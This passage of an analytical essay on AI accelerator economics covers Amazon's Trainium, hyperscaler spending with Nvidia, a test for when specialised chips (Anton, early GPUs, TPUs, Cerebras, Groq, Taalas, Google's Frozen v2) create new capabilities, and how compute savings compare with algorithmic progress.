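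Amazon's chip business brings in more than $25 billion a year at its current pace, and Chen reports that it is growing at a triple-digit percentage rate. But this figure covers all of Amazon's custom chips, including Graviton, an ordinary processor, and Nitro, which handles networking and security. It is unclear how much comes from Trainium. Most of the revenue also comes from renting out cloud computing, so it isn't directly comparable with Nvidia's chip sales. Hyperscalers spend more than twice that annual figure with Nvidia every quarter.

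Amazon says customers saved more than $2 billion by using Graviton and Trainium in the third quarter of 2026. If the chip business brought in about $6.3 billion that quarter, those customers would otherwise have paid around $8.3 billion, so they saved roughly 24%. Amazon chose the baseline for this comparison, and the savings and revenue figures may not cover exactly the same chips. Still, they suggest that Amazon passes a good part of the benefit on to customers, which it couldn't do if it used its chips only as a threat against Nvidia.

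Jassy also said that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, and that customers take the capacity almost as soon as it is available. That rate comes to about 2.3 million chips a year. The new Nvidia agreement covers 2 million GPUs over two years, or about a million a year. If Amazon were installing no other GPUs, more than half of its new AI chips would be its own. The true share is probably lower, because the 2 million are in addition to Amazon's existing GPUs and may not include earlier orders. A Trainium chip also does less work than a current GPU, so Amazon's own chips would make up an even smaller share of the new computing capacity.

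AI developers are following the hyperscalers into chip design. OpenAI has its own chip, called Jalapeño, and Anthropic is reportedly planning one. Both companies already have alternatives they can use to put pressure on Nvidia, since Anthropic runs its models on TPUs and Trainium, and OpenAI has computing agreements with AMD and Amazon's rivals. Their own chips are probably meant more to give them control over supply and lower their cost per token, although the chips could also help them bargain with Google, Amazon and AMD.

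### Why they still buy from Nvidia

Hyperscalers are spending more with Nvidia even as they develop their own chips. Their quarterly spending doubled from $24.2 billion in the July quarter of 2025 to $48.7 billion a year later, and reached $60.1 billion in the October quarter of 2026. Every major hyperscaler has ordered Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. OpenAI plans 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, more than the 10 gigawatts of its own chips that it announced with Broadcom.

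A hyperscaler can buy more from Nvidia each year even as its own chips replace some of what it would have bought. Suppose it needed 100 units of computing last year and bought 80 from Nvidia. This year it needs 250 and buys 160. Its Nvidia purchases have doubled, but Nvidia's share of its computing has fallen from 80% to 64%, and its own chips now do the work of 90 units that it might otherwise have bought. A company with no use for its own chips could also double its Nvidia purchases, so Nvidia's sales figures alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

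Fortune reports that all four companies still depend on Nvidia's GPUs for new data centres, which limits how far they could carry out a threat to buy less from Nvidia. As long as the shortage continues, the documented savings come mainly from using in-house chips and hardly at all from GPU discounts.

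## What would count as a new capability

Any of these chips can in principle compute whatever another can, given enough memory and time. Even a laptop could run a model with a trillion one-byte weights by reading them from disk at a gigabyte a second, though each token might take about 17 minutes. A chip can therefore offer something new only by changing the cost, speed or scale of a computation. Almost every new chip does that to some degree, so a test for new capabilities has to separate them from ordinary improvements.

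### Three questions

1. Does the chip make some operation at least ten times cheaper or faster?
2. Does that make practical a kind of model, or a use, that wasn't practical before?
3. Could GPUs reach the same point within a generation?

A chip passes if the answers are yes, yes and no.

The tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it has to be well above what a buyer would get just by waiting. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, it increases 2.2-fold in two years and 4.9-fold in four, and a tenfold gain takes almost six years.

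Even a huge gain in one operation may do little for the whole job. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science, gives the limit:

highest possible speed-up = 1 / share of the time that the chip doesn't speed up

If an operation takes up 20% of a job's time, doing it instantly makes the whole job only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. The test therefore also includes whether anything new becomes practical.

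A generation here means the time from starting a chip's design to deploying it at scale in data centres. *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) puts this at about four years. In that time, Nvidia can copy a competitor's idea as well as improve its own chips.

### Anton

Anton, a supercomputer that the New York company D. E. Shaw Research started running in 2008, passes the test. It simulates the movement of every atom in a protein and the water around it, which can help biologists see how the protein folds or how a drug attaches to it. At each step, Anton calculates the forces on all the atoms and moves each one slightly. A step covers 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps.

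The steps have to happen in order, because the forces depend on where the previous step left the atoms. More computers can therefore simulate a larger molecule, but beyond a certain point they can't simulate a longer period. The volunteer project Folding@home had used as many as 200,000 PCs, but they ran many short simulations side by side.

Each of Anton's 512 chips has 32 hard-wired pipelines, circuits that do little except calculate the force between two nearby points from their distance. Programmable cores on the same chip handle less regular work, such as calculating the forces from chemical bonds. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues, 2009) reports that a conventional processor typically spends 64% of its time on forces between nearby atoms. By Amdahl's law, speeding up only that part could make the simulation at most 2.8 times as fast.

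So Anton's designers also changed the algorithm. Programs usually calculate electrical forces directly for nearby atoms and use a grid for distant ones. The designers chose a longer cut-off distance and a coarser grid, which moved work from the grid to the pipelines. This raised the time per step from 88.5 to 184.5 milliseconds on an Intel processor core, but cut it from 39.2 to 15.4 microseconds on Anton. This and other changes left the programmable cores with tasks that make up only 4% of the conventional processor's time.

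The next table compares speeds on a standard test, a protein in water with 23,558 atoms in total.

| Machine | Simulated time per day | Time needed to simulate a millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Anton, 512 chips | 16.4 microseconds | 61 days |
| Fastest reported conventional cluster | 0.47 microseconds | 5.8 years |
| Conventional clusters as researchers normally ran them | About 0.1 microseconds | About 27 years |

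The fastest cluster used only two of the eight cores in each of its 512 computers. Adding more cores or computers slowed it down, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped. D. E. Shaw Research (2008) said a simulation is useful only if it finishes within months, so other machines couldn't simulate a millisecond in a useful time.

Before Anton, the longest published simulation of this kind covered 10 microseconds. Anton simulated a protein called BPTI for 1,031 microseconds and another, gpW, for 236, long enough to watch gpW partly unfold and fold again. Shaw and colleagues cautioned that nobody yet knew how accurate the underlying physical models were over such long periods, so it was uncertain how much biologists could learn from the results.

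Before building Anton, its designers estimated how long ordinary processors would take to catch up with it. In *Anton, a Special-Purpose Machine for Molecular Dynamics Simulation*, Shaw, Deneroff and colleagues (2007) expected it to be over 1,000 times as fast as what was possible when the project began. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they would become about ten times as fast during the five years of development. Anton would then be about a hundred times as fast as they were, and they would need another ten years to catch up.

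The measured lead was 35 to 160 times, depending on the cluster used for comparison. GPUs have since taken over much scientific computing, but they don't seem to have caught up. The Stanford CS149 lecture *Hardware Specialization* (2025) puts the third version of Anton at about 20 times the speed of a contemporary GPU, but gives no details of the comparison.

Anton's speed matters because its users couldn't get the same result by buying more ordinary computers. Most of the savings from TPUs and Trainium are on work that a company with enough money could do by buying more GPUs. Decoding is closer to Anton's problem because a model has to finish each token before it starts the next, and companies such as Cerebras and Groq design chips to speed it up.

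### How much a specialised chip can still gain

Specialised chips save energy mainly by avoiding the work that surrounds each calculation. A programmable processor has to fetch an instruction, work out what it means and collect the numbers it needs. The Stanford lecture estimates this overhead for three instructions:

| Instruction | Overhead | Most that a chip could gain by removing it |
|---|---|---|
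| One multiplication and addition | 2,000% | 21 times |
| Multiply two lists of four numbers and add up the products | 500% | 6 times |
| Multiply two 4-by-4 matrices | 27% | 1.27 times |

A specialised chip can improve a lot on one without matrix units, such as the GPUs of 2016. Current GPUs do most of their AI arithmetic with matrix instructions, so a TPU doing the same arithmetic has little overhead left to remove.

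The lecture's rules of thumb also suggest that a TPU is about twice as efficient as a GPU, well short of tenfold. Compared with good code on an ordinary processor, a GPU does about 10 times as much work per watt, a chip like the TPU about 20 times, and a circuit for a single fixed task 100 to 1,000 times. A larger gain would probably have to come from moving data with less energy, or from an operation that matrix units do badly.

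### The hardware lottery

An operation of that kind might already exist without anyone pursuing it. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better in principle.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but few took deep networks seriously until about two decades later. Ordinary processors handled matrix multiplication badly because all the data had to pass through a single channel to memory. In the 2000s, researchers found that GPUs, designed for video games, did it well. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

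GPUs pass the test easily compared with the ordinary processors of that time. They made deep networks practical for university laboratories, and ordinary processors never caught up. The clearest example in AI of a chip creating a new capability is therefore a merchant chip originally designed for graphics.

Hooker warned that chips built for today's models could make other ideas harder to test. The essay cites work by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. The networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Most of these chips' arithmetic capacity is in their matrix units, so an idea that can't use those units is at a large disadvantage.

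The effect can also reinforce itself. The Stanford lecture describes a loop in which chips are good at multiplying large matrices, so researchers design Transformers, which consist mostly of such multiplications, and chipmakers specialise further once Transformers become dominant. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Text diffusion may be a poor example, though, because a model that works on many tokens at once does more arithmetic for each weight it fetches, which suits existing chips quite well.

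It is hard to tell how many good ideas have been lost this way, as Hooker acknowledged, because nobody can rerun the history of AI on different hardware.

A company that designs both the model and the chip could in principle build hardware for an idea that runs badly on GPUs, without convincing Nvidia that a market exists. But Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million even in 2020, and noted that a chip pays off only if it remains useful for more than about three years. The company would have to commit that money before it could test the idea at full scale.

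Specialisation has already caused problems on a smaller scale. Google designed TPU v4i for inference, but it couldn't run PaLM, Google's best language model at the time, according to Patel, Cozma and Wong. The four hyperscalers have mostly built chips for models they already use, so on balance their programmes reinforce the hardware lottery.

### Why Google built the TPU

A critic could reject the tenfold threshold altogether and argue that cheaper computing is itself a source of capability. Suppose it costs $10 for an AI agent to complete a task that customers value at $8, so nobody will offer the service. If computing makes up the whole cost and becomes 40% cheaper, the task costs $6, and a gain of less than twofold can give customers a new service.

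The origin of the TPU supports this view. People at Google had suggested building special hardware for AI as early as 2006, but the matter became urgent in 2013, when the company realised that using AI at any scale would require twice as many data centres. Patel, Cozma and Wong date the start of the TPU programme to that forecast. Google could have paid for the extra data centres, but it might well have decided that the new features weren't worth the price.

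The first TPU did about 80 times as much neural-network inference per watt as ordinary processors, according to Jouppi and colleagues. At that ratio, inference work that would have doubled Google's electricity use on ordinary processors would have raised it by a little over 1% on TPUs. This estimate excludes the electricity used by the servers around the chips, so the real increase would have been larger.

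The first TPU probably made new uses practical and had a thirtyfold advantage over the GPUs of the day. It fails only the catch-up test, because Nvidia was selling chips with matrix units by 2017.

| Chip | Compared with | Tenfold gain? | New use? | Could the older kind of chip catch up within a generation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs for neural networks, around 2012 | Ordinary processors | Yes | Yes | No |
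| Anton, 2008 | Conventional clusters | Yes | Yes | No |
| First TPU, 2016 | GPUs | Yes, per watt | Probably | Probably, once they had matrix units |
| Ironwood, 2025 | Blackwell GPUs | No | None known | Doesn't arise |

The catch-up question also applies to the $8 agent. At the recent rate of chip improvement, computing would become 40% cheaper for everyone in about 15 months. A hyperscaler with a cheaper chip could therefore offer the service over a year before its competitors, which may be worth a lot of money. But it would only have the same capability earlier, and a large enough discount from Nvidia would have the same effect.

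### What a 40% saving buys

Cheaper computing can also produce better models, since a developer can train with more of it. A 40% saving is close to what SemiAnalysis estimated for Google's own use of Ironwood (see "What an in-house chip saves"). With the same budget, the developer can then buy 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as much computing. We can convert this into months of progress by asking how long a trend takes to deliver the same gain:

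months = 12 × log(1.67) / log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the saving equals 3.8 months of growth. Across Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold, it equals 4.4 to 3.4 months.

Developers also learn to train equally good models with less computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency, of roughly three- to fourfold a year. The two trends multiply, so if a developer uses five times as much computing power and gets three times as much out of each operation, its effective computing power grows fifteenfold.

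| Trend | Growth per year | Months of that trend equal to a 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips' performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 5.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, higher estimate | 4 times | 4.4 |
| Computing power used for training | 5 times | 3.8 |
| Computing power and efficiency together | 15 times | 2.3 |
| Computing power and efficiency together, higher estimate | 20 times | 2.0 |

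The combined trend is the best measure of how far the saving moves a developer's models forward. By that measure, a 40% saving is worth about two months of progress, and a tenfold drop in the price of computing would be worth only about ten months.

Efficiency may be improving much faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year for models from 2023 to 2025. This is the rate at which the computing needed to match an existing model falls, and matching a model is easier than being first to reach its level. If the same rate held for the leading models, the saving would equal one to one and a half months of efficiency gains.

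A developer whose computing costs 40% less than an otherwise identical competitor's gains a two-month lead, which doesn't grow unless the cost advantage does. Two months could still matter a lot in a close race.

The calculation also assumes that money is the developer's main limit. When the limit is electricity or the supply of chips, as it was for much of 2025 and 2026, the developer can't get 1.67 times as much computing at the lower price, so it saves money but trains roughly the same model. An in-house chip that adds to the supply, or does more work per watt, could then let the developer train better models even if it cost no less than a GPU.

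### Computing power and algorithms

Computing power may matter less than these trends suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time. For comparison, Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run.

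"Most" leaves room for exceptions. One commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting Kaplan.

Kaplan's statement doesn't quite fit the growth rates in the table. If computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency three- or fourfold, computing power contributes slightly more than half of the progress. For algorithms to dominate, efficiency must be improving faster than those estimates, or Anthropic's use of computing must be growing more slowly than fivefold. The second explanation is at least plausible, because Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude have typically been too high. The 40% saving is worth roughly two months in either case. For example, if efficiency grew fivefold and computing power threefold,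 the combined growth would still be fifteenfold.

Better algorithms still depend partly on cheap computing, because some help only at a large scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that such algorithms bring little benefit, or even do harm, in small training runs and become more useful as the runs grow. The Transformer seems to be one of them. In experiments cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, switching to it from the LSTM, an older kind of network, had the same effect as using about 6 times as much computing at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating these results gives a figure of about 91 times at the scale researchers were using in 2017.

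A researcher with very little computing power would therefore have underestimated the Transformer, and some of what people now count as algorithmic progress depended on chips that made large runs affordable. This makes cheaper computing more valuable than the two-month figure suggests, though probably only slightly for a single 40% saving. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations, the Transformer's advantage grew less than fivefold while computing grew a hundredfold. If that pattern held, the 1.67 times as much computing that this saving buys would raise the advantage by about 19%.

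Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the computing required doubled every year. Yet Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically, which suggests that many useful ideas still take little computing to test. Kaplan nevertheless called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cheaper chips could also speed up algorithmic progress at a laboratory that always has more experiments than chips to run them on, though nobody has measured by how much.

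## Chips built on different principles

TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs all combine matrix units with HBM, and all are slow at decode because they have to reread the model's active weights from memory for every new token. A few companies have built chips that avoid most of this reading. These chips are more likely than a TPU to pass the three-question test (a tenfold gain, a new use, and no quick way for GPUs to catch up), but most come from start-ups rather than hyperscalers.

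### The speed limit on decode

Reading the weights takes time, which limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user:

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (bytes of active weights + bytes of key-value cache)

Meta's Llama 3 70B uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. A B300 reads 8 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds per token, which limits the chip to 57 tokens a second. Long conversations lower the limit because the chip also has to read the cache. According to Patel and Singh, this model's cache takes up 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, which reduces the limit to 44 tokens a second.

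Operators can raise the limit by storing each weight in fewer bits. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all while reading its weights only once. Or they can split the weights among many chips that read at the same time.

The next table gives the limits for Llama 3 70B with two-byte weights and a short conversation. The last row is for Cerebras's WSE-3, which keeps the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. The chip can read 21,000 terabytes a second from SRAM (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*).

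| Hardware | Time to read the weights once | Limit for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One B300 | 17.5 ms | 57 |
| Eight B300s reading at once | 2.2 ms | 457 |
| 72 B300s reading at once | 0.24 ms | 4,100 |
| Four WSE-3s, one after another | 0.007 ms | 150,000 |

Adding GPUs helps less than the table suggests, because the chips also have to exchange results at every layer. If each token requires two exchanges for each of the model's 80 layers, and each exchange takes 5 microseconds, the 160 exchanges add 0.8 milliseconds per token. The limit for 72 GPUs then falls from 4,100 tokens a second to about 960, and doubling the number of GPUs to 144 raises it only to about 1,090.

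### Cerebras's wafer-sized chip

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a silicon disc called a wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras, a Californian company, leaves 84 identical sections joined in a square about 21.5 centimetres across. The chip has 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among them, so each core reads weights from memory beside it. Some cores on every wafer are faulty, so Cerebras includes about 70,000 spares and routes the wiring around the bad ones.

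Llama 3 70B is too big for one wafer, so Cerebras divides its layers among four. The first wafer runs a token through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. The weights stay in place, and only the token's intermediate results, about 16 kilobytes for this model, move between wafers.

This arrangement suits the WSE-3 because the chip's links to the outside carry only 150 gigabytes a second, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU's links carry. At that rate, replacing all the weights on a wafer would take about 0.3 seconds, far too long to repeat for every token. Xie and colleagues explain that faster links would be hard to add because the factory prints the same pattern 84 times. Any communication circuits for the edge would also appear in the middle, where they would waste space and block traffic between cores.

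*Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives measured speeds of 2,100 to 2,500 tokens a second on Llama 3.3 70B for Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, which contains three faster versions of the WSE-3. In May 2026, Cerebras served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second. VentureBeat reported that this was nearly seven times the speed of the fastest GPU cloud service.

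Even 2,500 tokens a second is less than 2% of the limit in the table. Each token takes 400 microseconds, and reading the weights takes only about 7 of them. Most of the rest probably goes to coordinating the cores and passing results from layer to layer and wafer to wafer. More memory bandwidth would therefore do little to speed up a wafer, although bandwidth is still the main limit on a GPU.

### Groq's many small chips

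Groq's processor, the LPU (language processing unit), also stores model weights in SRAM, but the current version holds only 500 megabytes. A model with 31 billion one-byte weights therefore needs at least 62 chips. Groq's software schedules all data transfers between them in advance, so the chips spend little time waiting for one another. Each LPU has about eight times the external bandwidth of a whole Cerebras wafer, so Groq can split a single layer among many chips.

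Hart reports up to 3,431 tokens a second on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. By the formula above, a single B300 reading one-byte weights couldn't exceed 258 tokens a second.

### What the speed costs

SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, while a single GB300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Most of these chips' drawbacks follow from that difference.

Four Cerebras wafers have 176 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140. The remaining 36 gigabytes can hold the caches of about 27 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, but the cache of one 128,000-token conversation would not fit. With the same weights loaded, a single Nvidia B300 would have room for about 110 of the short conversations or three of the long ones. Cerebras can move caches to an ordinary server's memory, but fetching them back takes time.

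Long inputs are now common. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026.

Larger models need many wafers. Cerebras stores Kimi K2.6 as about 500 gigabytes of 4-bit weights, so it needs at least 12 wafers for the weights alone. Two GB300s can hold the same weights. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one wafer system and its memory server cost $450,000, or $5.4 million for 12. They calculate that the price of 24 such systems would buy five GB300 racks. The racks would have 100 terabytes of HBM, compared with about 1 terabyte of fast memory on the wafers, and could serve far more users at once.

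Wafers are also poor value for prefill, which depends on arithmetic. One WSE-3 costs about as much as 16 GPUs, but it performs 15.6 petaflops with two-byte numbers, while 16 B300s perform 36. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the wafer by assuming that it can skip seven out of eight calculations.

Cerebras has responded by giving prefill to other chips. The company reports in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) that using AMD GPUs for prefill raised tokens per megawatt fivefold on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with no loss of speed. If the whole gain came from freeing the wafers for decode, prefill must previously have taken at least 80% of their time. AMD (2026) had projected a gain of up to fivefold for the much larger Kimi K2.6, but that figure came from modelling.

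Newer manufacturing processes won't do much to relieve the shortage of on-chip memory, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras increased its SRAM from 18 to 40 gigabytes between its first- and second-generation wafers, but added only 10% for the third. The company is exploring bonding a wafer of memory on top of the processor wafer. Groq's designers plan something similar with smaller pieces of silicon, which should be easier.

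### Is speed a new capability?

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, a service that ran its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras's chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times that of the standard service. At those rates, the model could produce about 45,000 tokens of reasoning in a minute instead of about 3,200.

Models generally do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, so a model running on a faster chip could produce a better answer by a given deadline. Speed would be a capability for a security team if only the faster chip let it diagnose an attack correctly in time to stop it.

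The published tests measure time saved on the same work, however. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, describes two that Cerebras ran:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Sol Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and was about as accurate.
- On GDPval, which consists of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs, Sol finished 5.6 times as fast with Ultrafast as without it, and the quality was the same.

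The first test compares two different models, which may have used different amounts of reasoning, so it is weak evidence about the hardware. The second is more useful. If token generation was 14 times as fast, a 5.6-fold overall gain implies that generation had taken up about 88% of the original time. The other 12% would include reading files and running programs. By Amdahl's law, even instant generation would then make these tasks only about 8.7 times as fast.

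A direct test would be to give the fast and slow versions the same deadline and compare their answers. Even then, an operator with ordinary GPUs could run 14 attempts in parallel and pick the best, which works well when answers are easy to check. Parallel attempts don't help with a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, much as adding computers couldn't make up for slow ones in Anton's protein simulations.

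Some customers will pay heavily for speed. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. When Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many of SemiAnalysis's engineers refused to switch. But their choice doesn't show that speed gave them a new capability, since the slower service could do the same work.

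The answer to the test's first question depends on which services are compared. Sol Ultrafast is 14 times as fast as OpenAI's standard service, but such services usually put many users on each chip to keep costs down. For Kimi K2.6, the speed gain over the fastest GPU service running the same model was less than sevenfold.

The third question is harder for Cerebras. OpenAI's later Ultrafast service for GPT-6 Astra runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, at up to eight times Astra's standard speed. The two standard speeds may differ, but GPUs seem to have closed much of the speed gap within months. The case for a new capability is stronger at several thousand tokens a second, where delays between GPUs become a serious obstacle. So far, SRAM chips have run only fairly small models that fast.

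### What Nvidia, OpenAI and Amazon did

Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025 to get access to the technology, and presented the Groq 3 LPU the following March, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Three months is too short to design a chip, so Groq must have done most of the work before the deal.

Nvidia's system divides decode itself between two kinds of chip. GPUs handle attention, since they have room for the key-value cache, and LPUs handle the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's weights. The chips have to exchange data at every layer, so the split depends on the LPU's fast links. A Cerebras wafer has slow links, so it is better suited to handling all of decode.

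On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would work with Cerebras too. Nvidia's GB300 racks will process prompts, Cerebras's systems will generate the tokens, and Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate them. The two companies plan to do the same with Vera Rubin and newer Cerebras systems in 2027. Nvidia can therefore sell GPUs even to customers who want a competitor's chip to generate tokens.

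OpenAI committed to Cerebras on Christmas Eve 2025, the day news of the Groq deal broke, according to The Information. It agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity between 2026 and 2028, with an option on another 1,250. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted work still to deliver, essentially all of it for OpenAI.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received the right to buy up to 33.4 million of its shares for almost nothing. Xie and colleagues value the shares at up to $2.74 billion, or roughly 10% of the revenue Cerebras expects from OpenAI. The shares work much like a discount, although OpenAI gets all of them only if it expands the contract. OpenAI had no chip of its own in use, but it still obtained a sizeable concession from a supplier that badly needed a large customer.

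The first result was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model released in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips* describes it as OpenAI's first production model to run outside its usual Nvidia hardware. In May, Xie and colleagues thought Cerebras could serve only fairly small models economically, and expected models with more than a trillion weights to run at less than 1,000 tokens a second. Cerebras has since served two large models commercially, Kimi K2.6 and Sol, at speeds close to that forecast, though the prices and profit margins are less clear.

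Amazon pairs its Trainium chips with Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. Trainium processes the prompt, builds the key-value cache and sends it over the network to the wafers, which generate the answer. Talpade lists AWS among the first companies with access to Cerebras's software for dividing the work this way. For Llama 3 70B, the cache of a 4,096-token prompt is about 1.3 gigabytes and would take 9 milliseconds to send through one wafer's links. The cache of a 128,000-token prompt would take almost 0.3 seconds, or about 0.07 if four wafers each received a quarter of it, and a user would hardly notice either delay.

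The decode chip in Trainium3SR now lets Amazon reach similar speeds on its own hardware, but Groq and Cerebras reached them years earlier, and their chips are available to any large customer. A fast decode chip therefore doesn't give its owner a capability that others can't buy.

Dividing the work could also make ordinary in-house chips more useful for saving money. A chip that handles only prefill needs plenty of cheap arithmetic, and another supplier's chip can do the harder part, decode. Trainium, TPUs and GPUs can all handle prefill, so their owners would compete mainly on price.

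### Models built into the chip

A chip can avoid reading weights if the designer builds them into its circuits. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. Its HC1 chip can run only that model, but it generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user and needs no HBM, according to *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip* in Tom's Hardware.

Taalas says the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and draws a tenth of the power. The speed claim implies that the H200 generates about 233 tokens a second. With two-byte weights, an H200 serving one user can't exceed 300 tokens a second, so Taalas was probably comparing speeds for a single user. An H200 can serve hundreds of people at once, so the gap in total output would be much smaller.

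Each new model requires a new chip. Taalas says it has to change only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, which takes about two months, CBINEWS reports. That may still be too slow for a leading developer. OpenAI introduced the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September, so a Taalas chip for Sol started in August would have arrived after Astra.

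A short life also makes each chip more expensive to use. If a model stays in service for a year and its chip arrives two months late, the chip works for ten months, compared with perhaps five years for a TPU. The chip would have to do six times as much work per month as the TPU to justify the same purchase price.

Size is another problem. Taalas's second chip, the HC2, is for models of about 20 billion weights. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips, all of which would become useless when the developer replaced the model.

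For small models, the HC1 passes the test's first question, and a GPU would struggle to match its speed because of the delays between chips. The second question is still open, since nobody has shown an important use that needs 17,000 tokens a second from a model this small. Even if someone does, the chip won't belong to a hyperscaler, because AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own GPUs.

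Google may be the exception. In July 2026, The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reported that the company was designing a chip around its Gemini models. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, had first proposed building Gemini's weights into the chip. Google set that design aside because each chip would have worked with only one version of the model.

The current design, Frozen v2, fixes part of Gemini's architecture (the sequence and shape of its calculations) in the chip but leaves the weights replaceable. A TPU determines many things while it runs a model, such as where to send data next. Frozen v2 would have some of these set in its circuits. It would work with new versions of Gemini as long as Google kept the same basic architecture.

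Google's engineers expect the chip to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. Removing instructions alone couldn't explain that gain, because the overhead on a large matrix instruction is only about 27%. Most of the gain would have to come from moving less data. The projection is at best rough, because Google hasn't yet decided how much of the architecture to fix.

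Google hopes to install the chip as early as 2028, but competing chips will have improved by then. If the projection is relative to 2026 TPUs and other chips' efficiency grows 49% a year, as their performance per dollar does, the new chip's lead will be about 2.7- to 4.5-fold in 2028.

Frozen v2 is most likely to pass the third question of the test. Nvidia doesn't know the details of Gemini's architecture and couldn't sell a chip that suits only one customer. A company has to own both the model and the chip to build one like this, so in-house design would have an advantage that no merchant supplier could easily copy. The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* predicts that Google will keep the chip for internal use.

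The main projected benefit is still efficiency. Google is short of computing power and has turned away cloud customers, and a chip like this would let it serve more people with the same electricity. But one of The Information's sources said the chip might also respond quickly enough to make new applications possible. If so, step 3 of the argument, that in-house chips are valuable only because they cost less, would no longer hold for Google. The company plans to make fewer of these chips than TPUs, treats them partly as a trial, and says not every project reaches production.

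### Analogue and in-memory computing

Fetching a number from separate memory takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh give a figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation, though these figures are for an older manufacturing process. In-memory computing reduces the energy used for fetching by doing the arithmetic where the chip stores the weights.

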